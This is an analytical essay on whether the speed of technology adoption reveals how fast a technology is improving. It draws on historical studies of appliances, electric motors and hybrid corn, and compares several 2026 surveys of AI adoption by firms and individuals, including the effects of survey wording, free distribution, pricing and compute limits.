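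By contrast, a firm that would gain only $20 a year buys sooner when the price falls faster. It waits about 20 years if the price falls 10% a year, but only nine and a half if it falls 30% a year. Faster progress therefore delays purchases by the firms with the most to gain and speeds up purchases by those with the least, so the adoption curve starts later and then climbs more steeply. A slowdown could also set off a rush of purchases, because if the yearly fall in price suddenly went from 30% to 10%, the first firm would stop waiting and buy.

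There is some evidence that firms behave like this. Karshenas and Stoneman's *Rank, Stock, Order and Epidemic Effects* studied when 1,056 British engineering plants adopted computer-controlled machine tools between 1968 and 1980, by which time 267 had done so. Plants were less likely to adopt in a year when the price was about to fall further. The published coefficients imply that the chance of adoption was about 6% to 11% lower for each additional point the paper's price index was about to fall, depending on the version of the model. A model in which firms consider only whether the machine would be profitable today fitted significantly worse.

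Karshenas and Stoneman had no record of what managers expected, so they used the price changes that actually followed. Their result therefore assumes managers foresaw those changes fairly well, which is plausible for a price that fell throughout the period. Weiss (1994), in *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption*, also found evidence for Rosenberg's argument among firms that expected their current best technology to improve.

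Waiting makes sense mainly when a buyer cannot get the money or effort back, and Hall observes that this is usually true of money and effort spent learning to use a technology. Someone who can cancel a chatbot subscription next month has little reason to wait, but a company that would have to retrain its staff and rebuild its software around one model has more, especially if it expects a different model to be ahead by the time it finishes.

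### When a jump in uptake is informative

A jump in use right after a model changes is evidence of improvement if the price, sales channel and group of users stay the same. A fixed price removes d from the formula. The same users have the same thresholds, and an unchanged sales channel means the jump didn't come from new people finding the product in an app they already had. The short interval between the change and the jump leaves little time for imitation to build up or for wages and habits to change.

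A seller who has changed prices in the past can estimate the size of the improvement. With the thresholds in the table, a 10% price cut would raise the adoption share from 30.9% to 34.7%. If a new model at an unchanged price has the same effect, it is worth about as much as a 10% price cut to users who were near their thresholds. But the same model would have added only 0.6 points when the share was 2.3%, so growing jumps in adoption do not mean that the upgrades are getting bigger.

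Fradkin states that reading a release this way assumes that nothing else of similar importance affected demand at the time, and that the release itself did not bring people to the platform or drive them away. Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes close to meeting all the conditions. Anthropic priced it the same as its predecessor, customers could use both through the same marketplace, and they moved from one to the other within weeks. That is decent evidence that they found the new model better for their work, although the total number of users need not have changed. The switch is more reliable evidence that the model improved than of how much it improved, and some customers may have switched because they trusted the Sonnet name.

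The growth in use of Gemini 2.5 Pro is harder to interpret. Use rose quickly after its release in March 2025, but Google first offered it on the platform as a free experimental version and limited how much developers could use it. The rise therefore reflects both the model's quality and its being free, and the limits may have hidden some demand. *State of AI* leaves xAI's models out of its chart of programming requests because xAI also gave them away for part of the period.

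A useful check is whether use of products that did not change also rose. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, use of open models on OpenRouter rose sharply. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) found that use of closed models from the leading laboratories surged as well. R1 had not made those models better, so at least part of the rise must have come from something other than a better product, such as the growth of the marketplace or the publicity around AI. Only R1's growth beyond that of its rivals could be evidence of how good R1 was, and even that would include the effect of its price.

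The absence of a jump is weaker evidence, since a real improvement may cross few users' thresholds, or switching may be too expensive or too much work. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) compared how many companies hosted each open model with how much traffic it received. A fair number of companies hosted Alibaba's QwQ-32B, but it saw little use. The study lists several factors that affect demand, including the cost of migrating and the work developers have already done to check that their applications run properly on another model. A developer who has spent months on such checks may not switch to a somewhat better model, in which case the improvement won't show up in the traffic figures.

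## Did past technologies spread fastest when they were improving fastest?

Products built on fast-improving technologies have tended to spread faster than products built on slow-improving ones. But there is little evidence that a given product spread fastest in the years when it was improving fastest. Comparing one product across years is closer to the question about AI, which is whether a single technology has started to improve faster.

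Many technologies do not have an obvious fastest period. Woo and Magee cite studies of 28 and 57 technologies in which performance rose roughly exponentially, so each technology improved by about the same percentage every year, though that percentage differed enormously between technologies. Uptake can still speed up when improvement is steady, as in the threshold model.

### Eighteen American products

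Woo and Magee collected adoption figures for 18 products that came onto the US market between 1898 and 1997. Fifteen spread among households, two among hospitals and one among farms. For each product, they measured how many percentage points of the market it gained per year as it went from 0% to 10%, 10% to 30% and 30% to 50%. They did this instead of fitting an S-curve, which would have required them to estimate each product's ceiling.

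They then matched each product to a core technology with a known performance record. For cars this was the piston engine, measured in watts per dollar. For washing machines and other appliances it was the electric motor, measured in watts per kilogram, and for computers it was the chip, measured by its number of transistors. The improvement rates range from 2.8% a year for tractor engines to 47.5% for MRI scanners. These rates compound continuously, so 47.5% amounts to about 61% over a full year.

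Seven of the products show how much both figures vary. The last three columns are in percentage points of the market per year.

| Product | Entered market | Improvement (% a year) | 0–10% | 10–30% | 30–50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dishwasher | 1912 | 2.9 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| Refrigerator | 1918 | 2.9 | 0.77 | 3.33 | 4.00 |
| Car | 1898 | 7.1 | 0.59 | 3.33 | 4.00 |
| Personal computer | 1975 | 36.3 | 0.91 | 2.00 | 5.00 |
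| Laptop | 1981 | 36.3 | 0.53 | 3.33 | 5.00 |
| DVD player | 1997 | 27.2 | 3.33 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| MRI scanner | 1980 | 47.5 | 1.11 | 3.33 | 2.22 |

Dishwashers took 50 years to reach 10% of households, and DVD players took three. For this first stretch, Woo and Magee's simplest regression is

ln S = −0.87 + 0.031k

where S is the speed of adoption and k is the improvement rate in per cent. A product whose technology improved ten points a year faster therefore spread about 36% faster on its way to 10% of the market. The same ten points went with about 23% more speed between 10% and 30%, and about 18% more between 30% and 50%.

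Improvement alone explains 45% of the variation in log speed in the first stretch, 26% in the second and 15% in the third, where the relationship is no longer statistically significant. Woo and Magee suggest that the effect weakens because the market is filling up. They add that the first buyers may be enthusiasts who care about performance, while later buyers may care more about low price and reliability.

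Household products that cost more than about $1,000 in 2015 money initially spread less than half as fast as cheaper ones. When Woo and Magee allow for price and type of buyer, the slope for improvement in the first stretch falls by about a third but remains significant.

### Working backwards from speed to improvement

Someone watching a new product spread knows how fast it is spreading and wants to infer how fast its technology is improving. Woo and Magee did not run a regression that predicts improvement from the speed of spread, but their published figures are enough to calculate one. The calculations in the rest of this part use their figures for the first stretch, up to 10% of the market, unless another stretch is named.

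If one product spread twice as fast as another, we would expect it to have improved about 10 percentage points a year faster. This inference is loose, because individual products typically differ from their expected rate of improvement by about 12 points. If those differences follow a bell curve, the product that spread twice as fast would be the faster improver about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

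Even this is probably too generous, because the products come from two different periods. The seven based on engines and electric motors entered the market between 1898 and 1936, and none of their technologies improved by more than 7.1% a year. The other eleven, all electronic products or medical scanners, entered between 1965 and 1997, and their technologies all improved by at least 15% a year. The later products may have spread faster because they improved faster, but American homes, shops and advertising had also changed a great deal between the first washing machines and the first DVD players.

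The year a product entered the market explains 54% of the variation in early log speed, more than the improvement rate does. Using both raises this only to 55%. If two products entered the market in the same year and one spread twice as fast, that one is expected to have improved less than two points a year faster, and the chance that it improved faster at all drops to about 55%.

Improvement may still have had an effect. The year of entry and the improvement rate are so closely correlated (0.84) that a sample of 18 products is too small to separate their effects, and some of the apparent effect of the year may be due to improvement. But most of the evidence for a link between improvement and spread comes from comparing early appliances, cars and tractors with later electronics.

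Among the eleven later products, which are a better comparison for AI, the correlation between improvement and early log speed is only 0.09. Between 10% and 30% adoption, the correlation is negative, at about −0.67, because DVD players and digital cameras spread faster than personal computers. I would not read much into a negative correlation from eleven products, especially since Woo and Magee measured improvement in transistors per chip for some and in stored data per cubic centimetre for others. Still, the data don't support the idea that the fastest-spreading electronic product must have had the fastest-improving technology.

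### Newer technologies arrive sooner

Evidence from other countries also suggests that the date matters. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) estimated how long 15 technologies took to go from invention to adoption in 166 countries, using records from 1820 to 2003. They included steamships, railways, telephones, electricity and the internet.

Countries seldom record the year they adopted a technology, so Comin and Hobijn inferred it from the shape of each country's usage curve. In their model, use of a technology climbs steeply just after it arrives and then flattens, so a country whose curve is still steep probably adopted late. For steam and motor ships, which they date to an American patent of 1788, the method puts adoption in 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria.

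Countries adopted technologies an average of 47 years after their invention, or 45 years in the published version of Hobijn and Comin's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010). Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half the countries in the sample, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. On average, this lag was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later a technology was invented, so it would be about 21 years shorter for a technology invented 50 years after another.

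Adoption times shortened at almost the same pace before and after 1950, so the trend began long before digital technology. As a baseline, forecasters should expect a new product to spread faster than its predecessors did, even if its technology improves no faster than theirs did.

Because the data stop in 2003, they exaggerate the trend somewhat. Comin and Hobijn date the internet to 1983, so no country can have an internet lag of more than 20 years, and countries that had yet to adopt it are missing from the average. The data cover well over a century of the telephone, so they can include much longer lags for it. Comin and Hobijn also discarded nearly a third of their estimates as implausible because those estimates placed adoption more than ten years before invention.

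*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, updates this work with longer records and more technologies. It applies a related method to 31 technologies in 139 countries and finds an average lag of 41 years. The lag was 14 years for personal computers, six for the internet and two for 4G mobile networks. The 4G figure counts people who live within reach of a network, whether or not they use it, so it mostly reflects how fast companies installed equipment.

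Adoption lags also don't measure how intensively a technology is used. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use technologies about 53% as intensively as advanced economies do. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that the spread of technologies no longer follows a logistic S-curve once intensity of use is included.

The telegraph and the car took around four decades to reach countries around the world, while ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days, according to the World Intellectual Property Organization's (WIPO) *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026). WIPO attributes ChatGPT's faster spread to digital infrastructure that was already in place. The comparison also times the telegraph and the car from their invention, but ChatGPT from the release of a finished product.

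### One product over time

Woo and Magee's figures allow a rough comparison of products with themselves at different dates. The average product gained 1.0 percentage points a year on its way to 10% of the market, 3.8 points between 10% and 30%, and 5.4 points between 30% and 50%. Uptake was about five times as fast in the third stretch as in the first.

Improvement rates did not consistently rise or fall as products spread. Woo and Magee compared each technology's improvement rate up to when the product reached 10% of its market with its rate up to when it reached 50%. The second rate was lower for ten products and higher for eight, about the split expected by chance. They conclude that adoption slows in its later stages because markets fill up, while the technology keeps improving.

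Woo and Magee's test is weaker than it seems. Its two periods begin on the same date, so the longer one includes the shorter one, which hides part of any change in the rate of improvement. CT scanners improved by 181% a year up to 1976 and by 85% a year over the whole period to 1985. A rough calculation puts the rate after 1976 at only about 30% a year. The test also stops at 50% adoption, when many products are still spreading quickly, so the evidence that improvement continues as adoption slows comes mainly from their graphs of longer records.

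The personal computer is a clearer case. Adoption by American households took about eleven years to go from 0% to 10%, ten more to reach 30%, and only four more to reach 50%, in about 1999. The number of transistors on a chip grew by 38% a year up to 1985 and by 32% a year over the longer period to 1999. Adoption was therefore more than five times as fast at the end as at the beginning, while chips were, if anything, improving more slowly.

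Transistor counts are an imperfect measure of what a household gets from a computer. Software, screens and prices also changed, and the internet, which reached 10% of households in about 1994, gave people a new reason to own a computer. Still, an observer in 1999 would have been wrong to conclude from the rush of buyers that chip progress had sped up.

### Factories that bought motors before they needed them

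Electric motors spread widely although they improved slowly. According to Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), steam engines provided around 80% of the capacity for driving machinery in American factories at the turn of the century. By 1929 electric motors provided about 78%, about 45 years after their first use in a factory. Devine calls this perhaps the most rapid and complete of the period's energy transitions. Yet in Woo and Magee's data, the power-to-weight ratio of electric motors grew by only 5.5% a year between 1881 and 1929.

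That measure leaves out the price of power, which affected who switched first. In 1891 electricity was usually cheaper than steam for workshops that needed only a little power, because small steam engines wasted fuel, but steam was still cheaper in large plants. As in the threshold model, the same motor was worth buying for one factory and not for another.

The first electric motors changed little inside the factory. A steam engine had turned a long iron shaft under the ceiling, and belts carried power from the shaft to the machines below. Manufacturers at first replaced the engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. One motor drove 1,200 looms this way at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut. All the shafts had to turn even when only a few machines were in use.

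Engineers then divided machines into groups, each with its own motor and a shorter shaft, and eventually gave each machine its own motor. Devine connects the larger gains in output to this kind of reorganisation. Manufacturing output per hour of work grew by 1.3% a year before 1919 and 3.1% a year afterwards. Electricity had replaced steam as the main source of power by 1920, so adoption had passed the halfway point before most of the productivity gain arrived.

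Paul David made this delay famous in 1990 by comparing the electric dynamo with the computer, whose effect on productivity had also disappointed people. In adoption figures, a motor turning an old shaft and a motor built into a modern machine both count as electrification. The share of power that was electric is therefore a poor measure of how well factories were using it, and an even worse measure of how fast motors were improving.

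### Corn that was already better

A product can also spread quickly because it has a large advantage from the start. Fink and colleagues trace the study of S-shaped diffusion curves to Zvi Griliches, who in 1957 analysed the spread of hybrid corn seed in the United States. He found that farmers switched faster in regions where hybrid seed added more to their profits. That finding concerns the size of the advantage, not how fast it grows. Seed that yields a fifth more than the old kind could take over a region within a few years without improving again.

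The timing had a separate cause. Breeders had to develop hybrids to suit each region, and they served the most promising markets first. Farmers in the South started late partly because suitable seed reached them late. A national adoption curve combines these supply delays with the hesitation of farmers who could already buy the seed.

Farmers hesitated considerably even in Iowa. For a study published in 1943, the sociologists Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross interviewed farmers in two Iowa communities. Only about one in ten had adopted hybrid seed by 1933, but nearly all had by 1941. Many had heard of it years before they planted it, and they often tried it on a small part of their land first. Their neighbours' experience helped to persuade them, so adoption could speed up even if plant breeding did not.

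Later work on industry found something similar. Woo and Magee note that Edwin Mansfield, in 1961, explained differences in how fast innovations spread largely by how profitable they were and how much investment they required, neither of which measures how fast an innovation is improving. A forecaster who sees a product spread fast has some reason to think it is useful and affordable, but needs separate evidence that it is improving quickly.

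### Improvement with nothing on sale

Technologies can also improve rapidly with no uptake. Jeffrey Funk and Christopher Magee studied 13 science-based technologies in their 2015 paper *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*. Funk later wrote in *What Does Innovation Today Tell Us About the US Economy Tomorrow?* (Issues in Science and Technology) that new materials had produced most of the rapid gains in performance and cost. Scientists and engineers found materials that made better use of a physical effect, which they could do in a laboratory before anyone had a product to sell.

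During those years the adoption share stayed at zero, so no one could have used adoption figures to tell these technologies from ones that were not improving. Woo and Magee also cite this work as evidence that improvement does not depend mainly on production.

The 13 technologies show that improvement without uptake is possible, but not how common it is, because Funk and Magee chose cases where it had happened. Woo and Magee's sample has the opposite bias. All of their products eventually passed 50% of their markets, so the sample leaves out technologies that improved quickly but never found many buyers, as well as products that spread quickly for a year or two and then vanished. The link between improvement and uptake would probably be weaker if both groups were included.

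The 18 products also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because some share the same improvement record. Five household appliances use the record for electric motors, three kinds of computer use the one for chips, and CD and DVD players use the one for optical storage. Laptops and tablets are therefore assigned the same improvement rate, yet tablets spread more than twice as fast on their way to 10% of households, so something other than the chips must explain the difference.

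Batteries show how long a technology can improve before it affects sales of a particular product. The price of lithium-ion cells, for a given capacity, fell by about 13% a year between 1992 and 2016, or more than 95% in total, but for most of that time very few people drove electric cars. A car needs far more battery capacity than a phone or laptop, so cells cheap enough for a phone could still be much too expensive for a car. Electric cars also need charging stations, and WIPO identifies the need for such new networks as a major cause of slow diffusion.

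Fink and colleagues put the average adoption lag for electric cars at 37 years, counting from a General Motors prototype of 1973. But electric cars were already on American roads around 1900, and counting from then would make the lag more than a century. The batteries became more than 95% cheaper within 24 years, which neither figure shows.

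## How fast is AI spreading, and what besides capability explains it?

AI is spreading quickly by every common measure, but estimates of how far it has spread differ. Published figures for the share of businesses using AI in 2026 range from about a quarter to nearly nine in ten. Much of the gap comes from whom researchers asked and what they counted. A change in either can also make adoption seem to speed up or slow down when firms' behavior hasn't changed.

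The lowest figure for AI use among firms is 25.0%, the latest result from the US Census Bureau, which surveys businesses of all sizes every two weeks (Kent Applied, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*). Among customers of the payments company Ramp, 55.9% paid for AI in September (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). Senior executives surveyed in four countries reported use at 69% of firms (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026, *Firm Data on AI*). The highest figure comes from a yearly survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (Bick, Blandin and Deming) counts people instead of firms.

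| Measure | Who is asked or observed | What counts as use | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census survey (Kent Applied) | US businesses with employees, of every size | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | Two weeks to 1 November 2026 | 25.0% |
| Ramp payments (Benaich) | More than 85,000 US businesses in Ramp's data | A payment for an AI product that month | September 2026 | 55.9% |
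| Executive survey (Yotzov and colleagues) | Nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | The firm currently uses AI | November 2025 to January 2026 | 69% |
| McKinsey survey (Tinkoff and colleagues) | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one business function | May to June 2026 | Nearly nine in ten |
| Survey of adults (Bick and colleagues) | US adults aged 18 to 64 | Any use of generative AI, at work or elsewhere | Second quarter of 2026 | 61.8% |

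### Why the figures disagree

Firm size explains part of the gap between survey estimates of AI use. Allen (2026) notes in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees but employ only about 27% of the workforce. The 0.9% of firms with at least 250 employees employ 56%. Large firms use AI more, so a survey that counts every firm equally gives a lower figure than one that weights firms by employment. In late 2025, the Census survey estimated that about 18% of firms used AI, while a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of executives estimated that 78% of the workforce had an employer that used it.

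Weighting the Census rates by employment raises the total only from 23% to 34%, which does not close that gap. This calculation combines Allen's published size figures with the rates by firm size, up to October 2026, that the software developer Simon Willison charts in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). It treats the largest firms as one group, though use may vary a lot among them. Allen suggests that some businesses take the Census question to mean substantial use, and that senior leaders may feel pressure to report that their firms use AI.

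McKinsey's respondents lean towards big companies too, since 36% work at organisations with revenue above $1 billion. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes Ramp's figure as more than half of "all businesses", but the data cover only businesses that use Ramp, and Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* suggests that these may be early adopters. Ramp's data also leave out free tools and AI features built into other software, but include subscriptions that nobody uses.

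Employers don't always know when their staff use AI. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) describes a US poll in which 36% of people who had used AI in the past week had used it for work, but only about 18% said their job gave them access to a chatbot. A survey of workers can therefore find a good deal of use that a survey of firms, or of their payments, would miss.

All five figures in the table are adoption shares, and intensity of use is much lower. More than two thirds of the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI in a typical week, but they averaged only 1.5 hours. Nine in ten said AI had so far had no effect on their firm's employment or productivity. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that when the Census Bureau asked firms what they had changed to use AI, 64% of those using it had changed nothing. These firms resemble the factories that attached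 an electric motor to the old shafts and belts.

Workers who use AI are using it for more of their hours, but the number of users is growing faster. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* shows that the share of employed Americans using generative AI for work each week rose from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Over the same period, the share of all work hours that involved AI rose from 4.1% to 6.3%. Dividing the second share by the first shows that the portion of a weekly user's hours assisted by AI rose from roughly 14.5% to 16%. By this calculation, about three quarters of the growth in AI-assisted hours came from additional users.

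### How a survey question produced a slowdown and a surge

The Census Bureau has asked businesses about AI every two weeks since September 2023, but it has reworded the question twice, which makes it harder to tell whether uptake is speeding up. The Bureau first asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share saying yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to close to 10% two years later, growing by 68% in the final year.

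In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart that split these answers by firm size. AI adoption among the largest firms, averaged over the latest six surveys, had peaked at about 14% that summer and then dropped to about 12%. Apollo's *AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies* concluded that the data were "starting to show a slowdown". Fortune (2025) called it a reversal after a steep climb. ITPro's *Large enterprises could be wavering on AI adoption* called the decline small and perhaps temporary, but also quoted a finance professor who took the chart to mean that "trillions in AI cap ex should probably be reconsidered".

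The drop was noticeable but too small to support that conclusion. Allen's figures imply that only about 440 large firms answered each survey in late 2025. If these were simple random samples, the difference between two separate six-survey averages would have a standard error of about 0.9 points, so a two-point fall is roughly twice what chance would typically produce. But of the chart's seven lines, readers noticed the one that had fallen furthest from its peak. Large firms were also the smallest group in the sample, so their line was the most likely to move by chance.

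Even a real fall would have covered only the use of AI to produce goods or services. A company whose staff wrote emails and summarised reports with a chatbot could truthfully say it did not use AI that way. Over the same summer, the share of American adults using generative AI rose from 51.9% to 54.5%, according to Bick and colleagues. GPT-5, released a month before the chart, scored in line with the trend, so capability had not stalled either.

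In November 2025 the Bureau broadened the question to cover AI use "in any of its business functions", and measured use jumped from about 10% to about 18%. Most of the jump must have come from the new wording, because businesses had not nearly doubled their use of AI within weeks. Measured use rose by 47% in professional services, where AI often helps produce the service itself, and by 159% in manufacturing, where a firm might use AI in the office but not on the production line. A chart that joined the old and new series would show a boom starting just after large companies had apparently begun to abandon AI.

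Under the broader wording, AI use rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. Between December and May, only firms with at least 20 employees showed a significant increase, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By October, even the smallest firms had reached 23.3%, according to Willison's chart. The average for the largest firms rose from about 30% in early 2026 to 40.7%. Any pause in growth among large firms in the summer of 2025 did not last, but because the survey question changed, we can't tell when growth resumed or whether it had stopped at all.

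The Bureau reworded the question again on 19 October 2026 because of an executive order on the government's terminology. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" and explains that this used to be called artificial intelligence. Willison pointed out that the new name could change people's answers.

Two surveys with the new wording had appeared by late November, and neither shows a clear effect. The last result before the change was 24.6%, and the next two were 24.2% and 25.0%. Whether the new results are low depends on the trend used for comparison. A straight line through the seven surveys before the change predicts 25.1% and 25.6%, so the new results are 0.9 and 0.6 points lower than expected. A line through all 24 surveys since November 2025 predicts 24.1% and 24.4%, slightly below the new results. (Both lines are calculations from the figures that Kent Applied lists.) The new wording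 may therefore have moved the results by a point in either direction, but there has been no change close to the eight-point jump of 2025.

Figures for single industries are less reliable for judging whether the wording affected answers. Use in health care and social assistance fell from 27.6% to 24.6% when the wording changed, but it had risen by 2.8 points in the survey just before, and it fell by three points between January and February 2026, when the question stayed the same. The new wording may therefore not explain the drop. The new question also gives different examples of AI from the November 2025 version, including marketing and coding. Some firms might recognize from these examples that they use AI, which would hide any confusion over the name.

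### Is AI spreading faster than computers did?

The best-known comparison with earlier technologies is *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024). It draws on surveys of more than 10,000 Americans in August and November 2024, with questions modelled on those that government surveys had asked about computers since 1984. In 1984, three years after IBM launched its PC, 25% of workers used a computer for their job. In 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, 27% used generative AI for theirs. Bick and colleagues conclude that AI has spread at work about as fast as the PC did.

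NBER's *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI* reports that AI adoption, counting all uses, was nearly double PC adoption at a similar stage, largely because of use outside work. AI was also ahead of the internet at that stage. AI has therefore spread faster than computers did among people overall, but so far not in workplaces.

Such comparisons depend on the start date chosen for each technology. The St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* uses the first mass-market version of each, dating the PC from IBM's model in August 1981, the internet from April 1995 and generative AI from November 2022. Woo and Magee dated the personal computer from 1975, which means it took nine years to reach a quarter of workers. Counting AI from GPT-3, an earlier model released in 2020, would add about two years to its time. With both earlier dates, AI took about four years compared with the PC's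 nine. This is a wider gap than the Fed paper's dates give, so starting from IBM's PC if anything made computer adoption look faster by comparison.

Epoch AI compared ChatGPT with household technologies from electricity to microwave ovens. It extended the historical trend to 2022, which predicted that a new technology would take about eight years to reach 10% of American households and ten and a half to reach 30%. It estimated that weekly ChatGPT use reached 10% of the US population in just under two years and 30% about six months later. It concluded that AI had probably spread faster than almost any technology in history.

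This comparison counts people for AI and households for earlier technologies. Counting households for both would probably put AI further ahead, because a household counts if even one member is a user. Adoption times have generally shortened, but that doesn't explain ChatGPT's early speed either. In Epoch AI's data, the time to reach 70% of households fell from around 40 years in 1900 to around 17 in 2000, but the time to reach the first 10% hardly changed. ChatGPT was well ahead of the trend in that early stage.

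Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the PC comparison ignores cost and hours of use. In Woo and Magee's sample of 18 products, those priced above about $1,000 initially spread less than half as fast as cheaper ones. An IBM PC cost well over $1,000 and ChatGPT was free, so a difference of that size could by itself explain why AI's overall adoption was nearly double the PC's. The comparison is rough because the 18 products differed in many ways besides price.

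Hours are harder to compare because there is no 1984 figure equivalent to today's share of work hours that involve AI. If the quarter of workers who used computers did so for two hours of an eight-hour day (an invented figure), computers would have been involved in about 6% of work hours three years after the IBM PC's launch. Generative AI reached 6.3% about three and a half years after ChatGPT's launch, so the two would have spread about equally fast. If the 1984 users averaged four hours, the computers' share would have been about twice as large. That is plausible, since many of them were secretaries and other office staff who may have worked at a keyboard for much of the day.

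AI has probably gained users faster than the PC did, and its lead is largest where it is cheapest to try. The evidence that it has become part of people's work faster than the PC did is much weaker.

### Free access on devices people already own

Most people who use a chatbot pay nothing for it. Epoch AI cites reports that ChatGPT had 110 million users in January 2024, including 6 million who paid, and 500 million in April 2025, including 20 million who paid. By these figures, ChatGPT's total users grew by 390 million in fifteen months, while its paying users grew by only about 14 million, fewer than one for every 25 users added.

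These numbers are also a reason to doubt that the most capable models drove user growth. Free users mostly had smaller or older models, and companies that offered their best model free usually limited how often people could use it. Most new users therefore cannot have come for unrestricted use of the most capable systems. They could still have come because the free models improved over the same period, so capability may have contributed to the growth.

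Even a free chatbot needs a phone or computer and an internet connection, but by 2022 most people who might want one already had both. A family that wanted a computer in 1984 had to buy the machine, and one that wanted the internet in 1996 also needed a modem and a contract with a provider. Bick and colleagues suggest that these differences in cost and ease of use are one reason AI spread faster. People downloaded the ChatGPT app 1.9 billion times in the year to September 2025, which would not have been possible if each download had required new equipment.

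For people who already use AI, software updates may be a closer comparison than computers. About half of eligible iPhones moved to a new version of Apple's operating system in around five weeks, according to Epoch AI. Paying developers moved nearly all their traffic on Anthropic's models to the latest version within two months. In both cases users had already bought the device, learned the product and set up an account, so they had little left to do except switch.

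Existing devices cannot fully explain how fast ChatGPT spread. Instagram and Spotify were also free to try and ran on equipment people already owned, yet ChatGPT reached 100 million users faster than either. Some of that difference must come from the larger number of smartphones in 2022, and some from publicity. But millions of other free apps ran on the same phones in 2022 and attracted few users. ChatGPT was also much better at conversation than earlier chatbots, which very likely contributed to its success.

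### AI inside apps that people already use

A company with a popular app can offer a new product to hundreds of millions of people at once. Meta did this in 2023 with Threads, a service for short public posts that people could join with their Instagram accounts. Threads offered little that Twitter had not offered for years, but its early growth was at least as fast as ChatGPT's. This shows how many sign-ups distribution can produce without new capability.

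AI companies can also add AI to products people already use. Google has added an AI mode to its search engine, and Microsoft has built its Copilot assistant into its office software. In late 2024, 14% of Bick and colleagues' respondents used embedded products such as Copilot. Meta has put its assistant, Meta AI, in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram, and claims it has a billion monthly users.

Epoch AI doubts Meta AI's figure of a billion monthly users, because nobody outside Meta can tell how many of them opened the assistant by accident. In Epoch AI's US poll, Meta AI was far behind ChatGPT and Gemini. The poll may understate Meta's position, since WhatsApp is most popular outside the US. Even so, a monthly count treats a single accidental use the same as daily use.

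Time spent in an app helps separate distribution from other causes of growth. Between August and November 2025, Gemini's user numbers grew by about 30% and ChatGPT's by about 5%, and Google's reach is an obvious possible explanation for the difference. But people who used the Gemini app in November spent about 11 minutes a day in it, more than double the figure in March, and accidental users would have lowered that average. Distribution may have introduced many people to Gemini, but something then made them spend longer in it, whether better answers, new features or habit.

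Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in 2026, is harder to judge. CNA reported in October that, by Mark Zuckerberg's count, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half. Meta can promote Muse to everyone who uses its other apps, and an agent that acts for its user may also attract people who had no use for a chatbot. A count of accounts cannot separate these causes. It would be more useful to know how many people still gave Muse tasks after several weeks.

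### Lower prices for the same capability

Developers can win users by lowering the price of what their models can already do. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, show that the cost of leading AI chips has fallen steeply per unit of computing, and better algorithms have also made models cheaper to run. A developer can therefore sell last year's quality for less this year. This is technical progress, but it can continue for years without making the best models more capable.

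Price lists are a poor measure of what it costs to do a task with AI. Developers usually charge by the token, and a more capable model may cost more per token but need fewer tokens for the same job. In an invented example, an old model costs $2 per million tokens and uses 50,000 tokens to check a contract, while a new one costs $4 per million and uses 10,000. The listed price has doubled, but the cost of checking a contract has fallen from 10 cents to 4. A model with a lower listed price can also cost more per job if it uses many more tokens.

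Cheaper AI matters most to customers who pay for each request. People on free plans benefit indirectly, through a better free model or a higher usage limit, while a firm sorting a million customer messages will notice every change in price. Fradkin's figures for OpenRouter fit this pattern, since traffic there grew about fivefold in early 2025 while spending per token roughly halved.

Something other than price often keeps a firm from adopting AI. Soto and colleagues distinguish the cost of running a model from the cost of fitting it into a company's own systems, which is often high and hard to observe. The listed price may be a small part of the total, as with the networked computers Hall describes. Falling prices can therefore lead many software developers to adopt AI quickly, because they have little to connect, but have little effect on a hospital that would have to connect AI to its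 patient records.

### When there is not enough computing power

A shortage of computing power keeps people from using AI as much as they want. Soto and colleagues write that high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, is becoming a bottleneck as models grow. Two Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, supply about 70% of the main type of computer memory worldwide and most high-bandwidth memory. A developer that can't get enough chips or memory has to raise prices, slow the service or limit how much each person can use it.

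Limits on requests affect how much people use AI more than the share of people who use it. Someone who can send a chatbot's best model only a few requests a day still counts as a user, but cannot use it for a whole day's work. In 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all limited use of some of their strongest models in this way. Outsiders can see the limits but not how many requests people would have sent without them.

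New data centres can cause a jump in use that looks like the result of a better model. Suppose a service's customers want to send 100 million requests a day, but its computers can handle only 60 million. If the company doubles its capacity, use immediately rises by two thirds, to 100 million, with the same model. If it instead releases a better model without adding computers, use stays at 60 million, even if customers now want to send 150 million.

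## How do release dates and withheld models distort the record of progress?

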